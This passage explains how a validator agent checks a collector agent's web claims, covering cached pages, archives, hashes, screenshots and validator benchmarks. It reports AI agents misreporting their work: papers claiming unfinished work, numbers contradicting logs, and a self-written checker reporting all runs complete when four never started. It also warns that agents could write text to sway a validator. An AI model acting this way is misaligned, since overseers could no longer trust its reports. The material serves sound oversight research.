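Some copies are much older than these typical lags. On 90 home pages that change often, Anthropic's tool used copies over an hour old for 65% of its answers, and copies over a week old for 7%. Chen and colleagues could determine those ages because Anthropic's programming interface reports when it retrieved each page. It also lets a developer request a fresh copy. The researchers found neither feature at OpenAI or xAI.

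Publishers can send an instruction called Cache-Control that limits how long a program may reuse a saved copy of a page. It made no difference to OpenAI's and xAI's tools. Anthropic's tool began to follow one Cache-Control setting on the test pages in mid-October 2026, partway through the study. The figures cover about eight weeks, and vendors can change how their tools behave at any time.

The three vendors with lasting copies also share them between customers. A validator that uses the same vendor's tool as the collector may receive the same copy that the collector read. This helps it check whether the collector quoted the text correctly, but a match is not evidence of what is on the live page. Failures also persist. After Chen and colleagues repaired a page that had returned an error, Anthropic's tool kept reporting the error for the whole test, up to about 11 hours. A validator could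 wrongly conclude that a working page is dead.

Reusing a stored result saves time and reduces the load on the publisher's server, but the result can match the question exactly and still be out of date. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) proposes estimating the chance that a page has changed before reusing the copy.

### How a search snippet goes wrong

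A search engine answers a query by searching an index of copied web pages, not the live pages. Its crawler, a program that moves from link to link, made those copies hours, days or weeks earlier. For each result, the search engine shows either a sentence or two that match the query or the short description that the publisher wrote for search engines, cut to fit.

A search snippet is only as recent as the engine's last crawl. It can also omit a condition, because the engine selects text that matches the query, and the condition is often worded differently. In the refund example from the first section, a search for the vendor's refund policy matches "full refund within 30 days" much better than the condition "bought directly from us". Opening the page solves both problems, unless the tool returns an old copy.

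If a claim rests on a snippet, the collector has to save the snippet, because repeating the search on another day won't reliably recover it. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) tracked the pages that three AI search engines cited over 90 days. It compared separate fortnights and measured how much of the variation in citations among a website's pages they shared. After two weeks the shared part was 40% for ChatGPT, 47% for Gemini and 22% for Perplexity, and after ten weeks it was 14%, 29% and zero. The engines write new searches for every answer, and the results of those searches also change.

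### A price that changed on Wednesday

Suppose the office wants the price of one software licence. On Monday a search engine indexes the vendor's pricing page, which lists $49. On Wednesday the vendor raises the price to $59. On Thursday the collector writes, "A licence costs $49," and cites the page. On Friday the validator opens the page and finds $59.

Friday's page shows that the claim is wrong now, but not when the price changed, so the validator can't tell from it whether the claim was already wrong on Thursday. To find out, the validator needs the trace of Thursday's calls, the text they returned, and the time the tool obtained that text.

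| Thursday's records | Explanation | What the validator should report |
|---|---|---|
| A search result with $49, and no page opened | The collector relied on an old snippet | Unsupported: the collector cited a page it hadn't read |
| The page opened, and its text lists $59 | The collector had the right price and wrote the wrong one | Unsupported: the collector misreported the page |
| The page opened, and its text lists $49, retrieved on Tuesday | The tool returned an old copy | Supported by Tuesday's copy, which the collector should have dated |
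| The page opened, and its text lists $49, retrieved on Thursday | The price changed after the visit, or differs between visitors | Supported when written |
| No trace and no stored text | Unknown | Cannot tell whether the collector made an error |

In every row, the validator should add that the page listed $59 on Friday. It should report separately whether the record supported the claim when the collector wrote it and whether the claim still holds. Anyone assessing the collector's reliability needs the first finding, while the approver, who is about to spend money, needs the second. A single "fail" counts the vendor's later changes as the collector's errors, and these false rejections become more common the longer the validator waits.

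If everyone sees the same price, the fourth row can't occur in the story as told, because the vendor had already raised the price by Thursday. The validator would find this record if the vendor had instead raised the price on Friday morning. If the validator found it together with an archived copy from Wednesday evening that lists $59, the site would most likely be showing different prices to different visitors. The validator would then need to know which country and account the collector browsed from.

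The third and fourth rows look alike when the tool doesn't report a retrieval time. The trace then gives the time of the collector's call, which may be days after the tool fetched the page. In that case the validator can confirm that $49 matches the returned text, but should report the age of the text as unknown.

### How often pages vanish or change

Researchers distinguish link rot, where a page disappears, from content drift, where the address still works but the content has changed. Link rot is easier to notice because the reader gets an error message.

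The Pew Research Center study *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024) sampled nearly a million pages that a public web crawl had collected between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, 25% of them were gone. The share was 38% for pages from 2013, 22% for pages from 2021 and 8% for pages collected earlier in 2023. These figures are conservative because the team counted only error codes and connection failures that clearly indicate a missing page. They also don't cover drift.

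Archives hold copies of some dead pages. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) rechecked 5.4 million addresses from Pew's wider dataset against the organisation's own Wayback Machine. It found that 16% were dead but archived, 10% were dead and had no copy, and another 18% were live but had no copy. Among general web pages, the archive had copies of only about half of the dead ones. Even that share may overstate its usual coverage, because the archive has taken in recent data from the same crawl that supplied Pew's sample. If the archive covers only about half of dead pages, the lower estimates of invented addresses in the previous section are more plausible.

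*Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) is the largest study of drift. It began with about 1.06 million links to ordinary web pages in scientific articles published between 1997 and 2012. For each link, the team searched 19 archives for the last copy made before the article's publication and the first copy made after it. If the text of the two copies matched, the team assumed the article had cited that text. Only about 30% of the links had such a pair. In August 2015, the team compared those copies with the live pages that still existed and had readable text. Of these 241,091 pages, 76% had changed.

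That figure counts any measurable difference in the text, and most of the changed pages still scored above 60 out of 100 for similarity. A similarity score also doesn't show whether a change matters. In the team's example, "birds eat cats" and "cats eat birds" score 100 on three of the four measures. Changing $49 to $59 would barely affect a long page's score. *Reference Rot Is Worse Than You Think* (2016) also reports that in 52% of the pairs, the text had already changed between the copies from before and after publication.

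A validator only needs to check whether the current page still supports the claim. Zhang tested this on 6,156 pairs of claims and sources from ExpertQA, the set of expert-written questions that Rao and colleagues used. ExpertQA's evidence passages date from 2023, about three years before the test. Where the passage had supported the claim and the page still loaded properly, a language model judged that 5.8% of pages no longer supported it. When Zhang treated every "success" response as the real page, the apparent rate rose to 21.9%, because this counted bot checks and error pages as pages that had changed.

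The low figure applies only to the pages that Zhang's simple program could read, which covered 40.5% of the pairs. So for sources of this kind, a validator returning after three years has more trouble reaching the page than dealing with changes to it.

Prices, stock levels and opening hours go out of date much faster. Huang and colleagues saved the results that agents produced on 77 tasks, such as choosing a product or planning a trip, and had them judged against the live web three times. The average score was 69.0% at first, 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30. Scores showed no systematic fall when the agents were run afresh a month apart, so the saved results probably scored lower because the web had changed. The score measures the quality of a whole result, so the 7.6-point drop is not the share of claims that had expired.

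Benchmark designers face the same problem as the office. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of long web searches, counts rechecking a live page as a new observation. It publishes page excerpts to preserve some of the original observations.

### What a stored copy can prove

The simplest way to capture a page is to save its text, address and retrieval time. This is enough for the $49 example if the validator trusts whoever stored the file, since anyone with access to it can edit it. Plain text also loses some of the meaning that layout conveys. For example, a crossed-out $59 beside a sale price of $49 becomes two prices, with no sign of which is current.

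WARC, an international standard that most large web archives use, keeps much more. A WARC file can hold the collector's request and the server's complete response, including the status code and headers, each with an address and a time. The request shows which language, cookies and program name the collector sent, any of which might explain an unusual version of the page. If the archive also captured the images, styles and scripts, replay software can reconstruct the page's appearance. However, a WARC file is no harder to edit than a text file.

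Copies made by someone other than the collector are stronger evidence. Programs can request them through a standard called the Memento protocol. A program sends an address and a date, and the archive returns the nearest copy it holds, along with that copy's actual date. The protocol can also list all known copies, which is how Jones and colleagues searched 19 archives at once. If an archived copy from Tuesday lists a price of $49 and one from Wednesday evening lists $59, the validator knows roughly when the price changed without trusting the collector. Often no copy exists that close to the date, and the nearest may be months away. The archive's crawler may also have received a different version of the page from the one the collector saw.

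### Hashes, timestamps and proofs of origin

A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, changing one character in the file produces a different hash, and no one knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the collector gives the hash of its capture to someone else, it can't later swap the file without detection. A hash stored beside the file doesn't prevent this, because a forger can edit the file and calculate a new hash.

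Hashes are less useful for deciding whether a live page has changed in a way that matters. A new advertisement or visitor count alters the hash of the whole page. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) reduces this problem by hashing only the human-readable text when comparing pages from day to day. Comparing these hashes shows whether the text has changed, but not whether the change is a new price or a corrected comma.

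A trusted timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain time. Under the internet standard RFC 3161, the collector sends only the file's hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs the result. If the authority is honest and its signing key is safe, the collector can't backdate a capture. But the collector could still get a timestamp for a made-up page, because the authority doesn't check where the file came from.

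It is harder to prove which site the data came from. When a browser connects to a secure site, encryption lets the browser verify that the data comes from that site's server. But the browser's owner can't use this to prove the data's origin to anyone else, because the browser and server share the same secret keys, and the owner could use them to forge a message from the server. TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, addresses this by adding a third party, often called a notary, to the connection. The collector and the notary each hold only part of the browser's keys, so neither can forge the server's reply alone. Once the collector has committed to the data it received, the notary can attest that the data came from that server. The collector can hide private data, such as a password, before showing the rest to a validator.

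This works only if the collector and the notary don't collude. The collector must also use the protocol during the original visit, because nobody can produce the proof afterwards. The proof covers only the data that one server sent to one visitor, so it doesn't show what other visitors received or how the page looked on a screen.

None of these methods proves that the page was accurate. The vendor may have mistyped its own price. Thomas Germain's false story about eating hot dogs, described in the first section, could have a valid hash, timestamp and notary's attestation, but these would only be evidence that his server sent it.

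### Can someone alter an archived page?

In *Rewriting History* (2017), Ada Lerner, Tadayoshi Kohno and Franziska Roesner showed that the Wayback Machine, as it then worked, let outsiders change what visitors saw without breaking into the archive. An old page often loads scripts and images from other sites. If the archive had missed one of these files, a visitor's browser might request it from the live web, or the archive might fill the gap with a copy from years later. An attacker who bought the other site's expired domain could supply a script that rewrote the page on the visitor's screen. The archive's stored copy of the main page stayed intact, so a validator can guard against this kind of attack by reading the stored response directly and checking the dates of any embedded files.

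An archive's operator can alter its stored copies. In February 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia were already debating whether to drop archive.today, which is unrelated to the Internet Archive, because its site had run code that used visitors' browsers to flood a small blog with traffic. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) reports that evidence emerged on 18 February that the archive's operator had replaced an alias in some saved pages with the name of the blog's owner. Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today* also reports the alterations, and says they were in saved copies of another person's blog post. On 20 February the editors agreed to remove the nearly 700,000 links to the archive.

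The extent of the tampering is unknown. One editor objected that a single unusual case is weak evidence about the rest of the collection. In the same discussion, Mitchsavl argued that an operator willing to alter some pages could alter many more with an automated tool. Removing the links also has a drawback, because archive.today holds the only known copy of many sources. A validator can reduce its dependence on any one operator by comparing copies from two unrelated archives, or by checking the page against a hash recorded when the collector first visited.

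### Capture rules from human rights investigations

Investigators who collect online evidence of war crimes have had to solve these problems for courts. The Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, which the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN Human Rights Office first released in 2020, sets out what to save for each online item:

- the web address and the page's source code
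- a capture of the full page, with the date and time
- embedded images and videos, with any metadata
- context, such as comments and details of the account that posted the item
- who collected it, from which network address and under which online identity
- a hash of the collected files

The protocol also advises investigators to keep one copy untouched as evidence, analyze duplicates of it, and record everyone who handles the material.

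Most of this also applies to an AI agent. The collector's network address and account help explain a price that other visitors don't see, and a full-page capture avoids the problem of a cropped screenshot. The whole procedure is too much work for checking the price of one licence, but a few items are easy enough to save for every cited page: the response as the tool returned it, the retrieval time if the tool reports one, the final address after any redirects, and a label showing whether the agent read a snippet or opened the page.

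The browsing tool should automatically save each page the collector visits, to storage that the collector can't edit. If the collector copies out the page instead, the validator has only asserted evidence, which is the collector's own statement of what the page contained.

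## How does a second agent test a claim against its source?

A capture of the page lets the validator compare the report with the text the collector read. The validator splits the report into claims and finds the passage behind each one. It then uses a program to compare exact values and a language model for whatever needs interpretation, and combines the results into a verdict.

### One claim through all the steps

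Suppose the office's collector writes, "The vendor has new prices. Since 1 September 2026 it has charged $49 a month per licence on the annual plan, for orders of at least 20." The collector cites the vendor's pricing page, and the browsing tool saved a copy of the page during the visit.

The validator first splits this text into claims and replaces "it" with the vendor's name, so that each claim makes sense alone. The first sentence is a single claim. The second gives a price, a start date and a minimum order. The validator can look these up separately, but it has to keep them together as one claim. On its own, "The annual plan costs $49 a month" is broader than what the collector wrote, and would be false for an order of five licences.

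Next, the validator records where the page supports each part of the claim. The price is in the "Annual" row of a table, the date is in the line above the table, and the minimum order is in a footnote. Each quoted passage must include the headings and notes that give it meaning, because a cell containing only "$49" doesn't show what the price is for. A program confirms that the quoted words occur in the stored copy.

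The program then checks for exact matches between $49 and the figure in the table, and between 1 September 2026 and the date above it. A program takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it can't resolve every value. For example, "09/01/2026" on a vendor's page means 1 September if the vendor is American and probably 9 January if it is British.

The program must also check what the number refers to. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-examined AI-written research papers along with the agents' result files. People labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files, but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A program that only checked whether a number appeared anywhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. The equivalent mistake on the vendor's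 page would be to accept $49 because it appears in the row for a cheaper plan.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program that also scores whether the words around a number identify the right result. Of the 85 numbers it passed, the human labellers could trace 78 (92%) to the right source. But it passed only 23% of all the numbers, and most of the rest were also sound. A language model given the same evidence accepted more of the sound numbers, but also about three times as many misattributed ones. A strict program can therefore be used to clear claims, but those it can't clear should go to a model or a person instead of being counted as false.

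In the example, the footnote reads "Annual pricing for teams of 20 seats and up." The validator has to interpret whether this means orders of at least 20 licences, so it uses a language model in a separate call. The model is given only the claim and the passage, so its answer can't be influenced by the collector's reasoning or by a confident tone in the rest of the report. But it will miss any exception further down the page, so the search for passages has to be thorough.

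The validator then gives a verdict on the whole claim, which depends here on the footnote.

| What the stored copy contains | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "Annual pricing for teams of 20 seats and up" | Supported |
| The price and date, but nothing about a minimum order | Partly supported |
| "Annual pricing for teams of 50 seats and up" | Contradicted |
| A bot check in place of the pricing page | Insufficient material |

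Only a fully supported claim passes. When a claim fails, the next step depends on the reason. If the source supports only part of the claim, the collector can remove the unsupported part or find another source for it. If the source contradicts the claim, the claim needs correcting. If there isn't enough material to judge the claim, someone has to obtain the page.

### Rules for missing pages and half-supported claims

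*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares reports from deep research agents, provides written rules for these verdicts. When a claim could affect a report's score, the judge can ask a second model to check it against the cited pages. The judge must quote the claim exactly and explain how the answer would matter.

As in EverydayBench, a page that can't be retrieved doesn't count as a contradiction, because the checker has nothing to compare the claim with. The checker therefore has to identify a retrieved passage whenever it returns "supported", "partial" or "contradicted".

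A source that supports only one component of a claim gives partial support. If the pricing page confirmed $49 but didn't mention a minimum order, a verdict of "supported" could lead the approver to rely on a condition that the collector had made up. A verdict of "contradicted" would also be wrong, because nothing on the page conflicts with the claim. Figures that apply under different conditions, such as a price of $39 for schools and $49 for businesses, don't contradict each other either.

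The rules also exclude search snippets and the model's own memory as evidence. They require separate verdicts on the citation and the fact. The checker judges the citation from the cited pages alone, then may search for other sources to judge the fact. If the citation is bad, finding a good source later doesn't change that verdict. The previous section similarly gave two separate findings on the $49 price.

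In one case, a report on removing alcohol from wine described a machine called a spinning cone column and gave its operating temperatures, but the study it cited was about a different process called GoLo. The subjects were similar enough that a quick look could have missed the mismatch. The checker noticed it, and the report's score on that evidence criterion fell from 4 to 3 out of 5.

Wu and colleagues found that the checker sometimes lowered a score because it couldn't access a source, even though its instructions prohibited this. A program could enforce that rule more reliably by allowing only the verdict "insufficient material" when the tool has retrieved no page text.

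There is also no evidence yet that these checks improve the benchmark's overall judgments. The evaluator agreed with a human reviewer on 69 of 80 pairs of reports both with and without the checker's findings. This test is insensitive because one bad citation rarely decides which of two long reports is better. It also doesn't measure how often the individual verdicts were right.

### How Sauron separates finding evidence from checking it

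Sauron, a validator that Sanayei and colleagues built at Scale AI and the University of Arizona, applies the separate steps to agents that carry out tasks. It checks written requirements, such as "the stored house-fund goal is $20,000", against the agent's trace and the final state.

First, a language model called the investigator receives the user's request and up to 12 related requirements. The trace and state are too long to read in full, so the investigator searches them with read-only tools that return at most 24,000 characters at a time. A smaller model writes a short overview to show the investigator where to look, but the overview can't count as evidence.

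When the investigator finds something useful, it submits a claim with a type and a locator, which gives the exact place in the record. The type might be a stored value, the order of two events, or a conflict between the trace and the state. The type determines what the locator must contain, so a claim about the order of events must cite exactly two events.

A separate evidence verifier uses the locator to fetch the original content, so the investigator can't pass off a misquotation as the source. A program checks exact claims, such as a claim that a stored value is $20,000. A model call, which the paper calls a faithfulness checker, checks interpretive claims. It sees only the claim and up to 12,000 characters of the cited content, and it allows paraphrase but rejects added facts or causes. For example, a claim that the agent emailed a report fails if the cited email isn't in the record.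 The verifier returns each rejected claim with a reason, and the investigator can revise it.

Claims that something is absent need more care. A search with no matches doesn't prove absence, because the investigator may have used the wrong words or seen only part of the record. Sauron checks every recorded call to confirm that an agent never called a particular tool. Similarly, a validator would have to read the whole pricing page before reporting that it lists no minimum order.

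After the investigator proposes a verdict, a verdict finalizer decides whether the verified claims support it. Both acceptances and rejections need verified evidence. If a requirement covers every item in a set, the evidence must too, and for larger groups of requirements another model call checks that it does. Each verdict comes with a receipt that lists the claims behind it and their locators, so a person can retrace the decision without reading the full record.

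By default, Sauron allows 15 minutes and 400,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) for one requirement, plus five minutes and 150,000 tokens for each further requirement in the group. When the time or tokens run out, the investigator gets one last turn to decide from the evidence it has already verified. Sauron then rejects anything still unresolved and marks it as missing evidence.

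Rejection by default makes sense when the verdicts are rewards for training an agent, because otherwise the agent could be rewarded for unconfirmed work. In a web report, it would give "contradicted" and "insufficient material" the same verdict, and the reviewer would need to see the missing-evidence mark to tell them apart.

### How well Sauron works

Sanayei and colleagues compared five validators on 100 recorded tasks in which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 acted as a personal assistant in a simulated environment. Two people had independently judged whether the agent met each of the tasks' 2,586 requirements, and about 30% were failures. The table shows the results when every validator ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. F1, a score from 0 to 1, combines the share of a validator's rejections that were right with the share of failures it caught.

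| Validator | Evidence available besides the reply | F1 | False acceptances | False rejections | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | State and trace | 0.96 | 21 | 44 | $298 |
| Gandalf | State | 0.92 | 43 | 78 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Changes in the state | 0.92 | 60 | 64 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | None | 0.65 | 131 | 557 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | State and trace | 0.52 | 111 | 1,093 | $235 |

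Sauron also had the highest F1 with each of the seven other models tested. Agent-as-a-Judge came last even though it could read the same kinds of evidence, so access to evidence isn't enough to make a good validator.

Sauron falsely accepted about 3% of the failed requirements and falsely rejected just over 2% of the others. If it had the same error rates on 1,000 web claims, 50 of them unsupported, it would correctly reject about 49 and wrongly reject about 23. Nearly a third of its rejections would be wrong, compared with 81% in the first section's example. A reviewer would still need to check the rejections.

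A second test used 637 pairs of records. One record in each pair had a planted fault, such as a deleted tool call, an unrequested email or a reply that claimed an action the agent had never taken. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean records.

Sauron scored lower on real errors than on planted faults. TRAIL contains 148 traces from other agents, in which people marked 841 errors. On traces from GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, Sauron found an average of 73% of the error locations, compared with 55% for the best rival. On software tasks it found 43%. It identified both the location and the type of error in only 44% of the GAIA cases and 10% of the software ones. In the planted-fault test, Sauron checked each record against one requirement aimed at the fault, whereas in TRAIL it had to search the whole trace for 21 types of error.

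To find out which parts of the design mattered, the team changed one at a time and repeated the test on 860 decisions.

| Change to Sauron | Change in F1 | Cost relative to the full version |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the trace | −0.15 | 1.00 |
| Whole trace given to the investigator at once | +0.01 | 3.03 |
| No faithfulness checker | −0.03 | 0.66 |
| No checks of claims by program or model | −0.03 | 0.60 |
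| Model checks in place of program checks | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| A separate investigation for each requirement | −0.01 | 1.63 |

The trace made the largest difference, but it would probably help less on ordinary tasks, because 354 of the 860 decisions came from the planted-fault test, where many faults were visible only in the trace. Checking each claim independently raised F1 by 0.03 and accounted for about 40% of the cost. Using a program to compare exact values made no measurable difference, because exact claims were rare and the model handled them well. It could help more with web reports full of prices and dates.

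The tests used simulated personal-assistant tasks and recorded traces, not live web reports. A validator checking a web report may also have to handle missing captures, pages that differ between visitors, and sources that disagree. Sanayei and colleagues warn that an agent could still mislead the model-based checks by writing text intended to influence the validator.

### Why checking the finished text is weaker

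A collector can write the same sentence whether it ran a search or only claims to have run it. A validator that sees only the finished text can look for internal contradictions and implausible statements, but it has to trust the collector's account of its own work.

The planted-fault test shows what the trace adds, because the team gave two of the validators the same cases with and without it.

| Validator | Faults caught | False alarms |
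|---|---|---|
| Autorubric, reply only | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric, with the full trace | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf, without the trace | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf, with the full trace | 74% | 7% |

Given only the reply, Autorubric flagged clean records more often than faulty ones. It did better when it also had the trace, and its grading instructions were the same in both versions, so the improvement came from the trace. Even when Gandalf could read both the trace and the state, it missed many conflicts between them. When an agent had reported one value and the state contained another, Gandalf flagged clean records more often than faulty ones. Sauron did much better on these cases because its investigator has to compare the two.

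Research papers written by agents present the same problem on a larger scale. For the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions, asked ten scientists for unpublished follow-up ideas to 15 papers. Nine agents attempted each idea and submitted a paper, the code and the logs. A judge running on GPT-6 Astra then checked whether each paper matched the work. These are the agent-written papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-examined.

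Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 of them the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent hadn't completed. These problems overlapped. A single failed item was enough to fail the check, but 104 submissions would still have failed under a looser threshold of 90%.

Someone reading only the paper would have nothing to compare its numbers or methods with, so most of these failures would be hard or impossible to see. Lee and colleagues don't report a text-only judge's score on the same submissions, so their study doesn't measure how many of the failures such a judge would miss.

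A validator also shouldn't take its checklist from the agent it is checking. In one case, an agent running on Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings, but its launch script left out one of the settings. The agent then wrote a completion checker that used the launch script's list. The checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. The validator needed to compare the log with the original plan.

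The figure of 114 depends on which model judges the submissions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of them with another company's model, which ranked the groups of agents in the same order but passed twice as many submissions. A later section discusses whether two models are likely to share the same mistakes.

A validator without the collector's trace can still open the pages that a web report cites, which is much better than judging the prose alone. But if a cited page happens to support the claim, the validator can't tell whether the collector read it.

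### How accurate are these checks?

Researchers were testing whether sources supported claims before agents wrote long reports. The 2021 work by Rashkin and colleagues supplied the "according to this source" test described in the first section. In 2023, Gao and colleagues released ALCE, a benchmark that automatically scores answers on citation precision and recall. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, a 2023 audit found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences from commercial AI search engines. In 2024, Tang, Laban and Durrett trained MiniCheck, a small model that checks claims against documents about as accurately as GPT-4, at a far lower cost.

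There is no single accuracy figure for current validators, because studies ask them different questions.

| Validator | Human judgments used for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sanayei and colleagues | 2,586 requirements for assistant tasks | Agreed on 97% |
| Mulakkayala and colleagues | 6,921 claims in answers based on retrieved text | Flagged about 86% of unsupported claims and 27% of the others |
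| Hirsch and colleagues | 50 sentences, each with one of six labels | Agreed on 76% |
| Wu and colleagues | Which of two reports has better evidence, or a tie, for 80 pairs | Agreed on 59% |

The test by Mulakkayala and colleagues is the closest to checking a cited claim, and its error rates are much higher than Sauron's. Sauron's 97% may therefore not carry over to validating web claims.

Human labels are also less certain than such percentages suggest. The two people who judged Sauron's 2,586 requirements disagreed on about 5% of them, and a senior annotator settled the differences. Sauron disagreed with the settled labels on only 2.5%, or 65 cases. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 and found that only three disagreements were about what the evidence showed, while the rest were about how to read the requirement.

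In 48 cases, Sauron interpreted the wording more strictly than the annotators did. For example, one requirement was that a report give the next Amazon Prime billing date as May 22, 2026. The annotators accepted "next billing May 22", but Sauron rejected it. Sauron was more lenient in six cases. In one, the requirement was a stated total of $2,040 in debt payments, and Sauron accepted payments of $1,470 and $570, but the annotators didn't. Running out of budget caused only two of the errors.

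A model can also give the same work different grades when it repeats the grading. Lee and colleagues had two models each grade the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade every time for 86.5% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%.

An office can prevent some of these disagreements by deciding in advance whether to accept a date without a year, a rounded amount, or a total that the reader has to add up. The right choice depends on how the office will use the claim. A price rounded to the nearest ten dollars may be good enough for a market overview, but not for a purchase order.

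## What does a screenshot leave out, and how well do models judge from screenshots?

The validators in the previous section worked mostly from text. An agent that operates a browser by sight instead leaves a series of screenshots and a list of clicks and keystrokes. Sometimes a screenshot is the only evidence that a page listed a certain price or that a form went through. Even a genuine screenshot can lead a validator to the wrong verdict, because it shows only part of one screen at one moment.

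### How a genuine screenshot misleads

Suppose the office's agent looks up the licence price on the vendor's site and then updates the billing details on the office's account. Its screenshots could mislead a validator in at least seven ways.

| Problem | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Content lies below the visible area | The price of $49 is in view, but the footnote about a 20-licence minimum is not | A capture of the full page |
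| A crop removes the context | The cropped price table omits the "Schools" tab that the agent had selected | The whole window, with the date, account and filters |
| The frame comes before the action took effect | The form is complete, but the agent hasn't yet clicked "Submit" | The next frame |
| The edit isn't saved | The new address is in the form, but the account still holds the old one | The same page after a reload |
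| A message vanished | "Card declined" appeared for three seconds between two frames | The server's response in the trace |
| The final screen has nothing to do with the task | The agent changed the address and then went back to the home page | The frame that follows the change |
| Small text is hard to read | The judge reads $49 as $43 | An enlargement, or the page's text |

Similar problems occur in recorded runs. Sun and colleagues, who built the validator VeriCUA, describe a shopping task that ended on a screen of cheap shoes. The page's accessibility tree, a text outline that browsers build for screen readers, showed that the agent had searched by keyword instead of opening the right category, and that some prices were over the limit. In another run, a phone agent gave a convincing answer about a park, and two of three judges accepted it, but a map from 18 steps earlier included a closer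 park.

A validator can easily mistake when a screenshot was taken because recording formats differ. Some pair each action with the screen before it, and others with the screen after it. If the format uses the screen before, the screenshot stored with a click on "Save" shows the form before it was saved, so the validator has to look at the next frame. For this reason, VeriCUA labels every frame as coming before or after the relevant action.

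Small text becomes harder to read when a judge receives a reduced image. In Sun and colleagues' tests of recorded runs, the competing judges saw images no more than 1,280 pixels on the longer side. A 4K screen is about 3,840 pixels wide, so letters 12 pixels high would shrink to four. Agents misread text too. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote the name "Cardon" as "Caron" while shopping for face wash.

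### What a useful screenshot must show

A validator needs to know which page, account and moment a screenshot came from, and what lay outside the frame. For a claim that matters, the browsing tool should therefore save:

- the full page, or several overlapping frames that cover it
- the address, the account, and any selected tab, filter, currency or date range
- the capture time and the action that the frame follows
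- a second frame after reloading the page, if the agent changed something
- small print at its original size

Even a complete screenshot can omit the fact that determines whether the agent did its task correctly. In one of Sun and colleagues' cases, a user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Only a fresh inspection of the phone's stored files revealed the extra clips, and two other validators accepted the run.

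Saving a page's text alongside the screenshot helps a model base more of its verdicts on specific evidence. When VeriCUA had only screenshots of recorded web tasks, its detailed inspection settled 33% of the runs, and it fell back on a quick first judgment for the rest. When it also had the pages' accessibility trees, which record their text and structure, it settled 75%. Accuracy was 80% in both cases. With the trees alone, accuracy fell to 76.7%, which suggests that the screenshots still added useful information.

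A screenshot can also help check a written answer. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of long web searches, uses one tool to extract details such as names and prices from an agent's answer, and another to check them with a screenshot of the corresponding page.

### Which frames does the judge see?

A run can produce more than a hundred screenshots. Giving them all to a model may overload it, while giving it only the last few may leave out the evidence.

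The influential judge from WebVoyager, a 2024 benchmark of tasks on live websites, receives the task, the agent's final answer and the screenshots, but not the list of actions. If there are too many screenshots, it receives only the most recent ones. The default limit is 30, according to Rosset and colleagues, but *FocusMem* (2026), a study of memory for agents, gave it only the last five. In its original test on 300 tasks, the judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70.

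Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, found lower agreement on harder tasks. Six agents attempted 300 tasks across 136 websites, and at least two people labelled each run. WebVoyager's judge agreed with the human labels 73.9% of the time with GPT-4o and 78.7% with the newer o4-mini. The disagreements arose mainly because the judge accepted claims in the agents' final answers about things that hadn't happened.

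Xue and colleagues built WebJudge to avoid this. It works in three steps:

1. A model lists the key points of the task, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot and scores its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that reach a threshold.
3. It decides whether the agent succeeded from the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions.

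With o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people 85.7% of the time. For OpenAI's Operator agent, which often produced over 100 screenshots, WebJudge agreed with people 83.7% of the time, WebVoyager's judge 78.3%, and a judge that saw only the final frame 73.3%.

WebJudge never reads the agent's final answer. This prevents false claims of success from affecting its judgment, but also makes it unsuitable for checking a collector's report. If the agent opened the right page and then reported $94 instead of $49, WebJudge could not detect the error.

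An agreement rate also doesn't show which errors a judge makes. *StructAgent* (2026) tested a judge modelled on WebJudge on 150 labelled runs. The judge agreed with people on 129, falsely accepted seven and falsely rejected 14. The paper lists the seven as "4.7% false positives", which is their share of all 150 runs. The false acceptance rate is their share of only the failed runs, so it would be 9.3% if half of the 150 had failed.

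### How the Universal Verifier works

Rosset and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase, released the Universal Verifier in April 2026. It reads the final answer as well as the actions and screenshots, and searches separately for evidence on each requirement. Its algorithm has ten steps:

1. **Write the rubric.** A model lists separate requirements from the task alone, before it sees the run.
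2. **Score the screenshots.** A model rates the relevance of every screenshot to every requirement.
3. **Select the evidence.** For each requirement, the verifier keeps the few screenshots with the highest scores.
4. **Describe the evidence.** A model writes down what each selected screenshot reveals about the requirement.
5. **Settle the conditions.** The verifier drops any requirement that doesn't apply, such as buying ordinary blueberries only if organic ones are unavailable.
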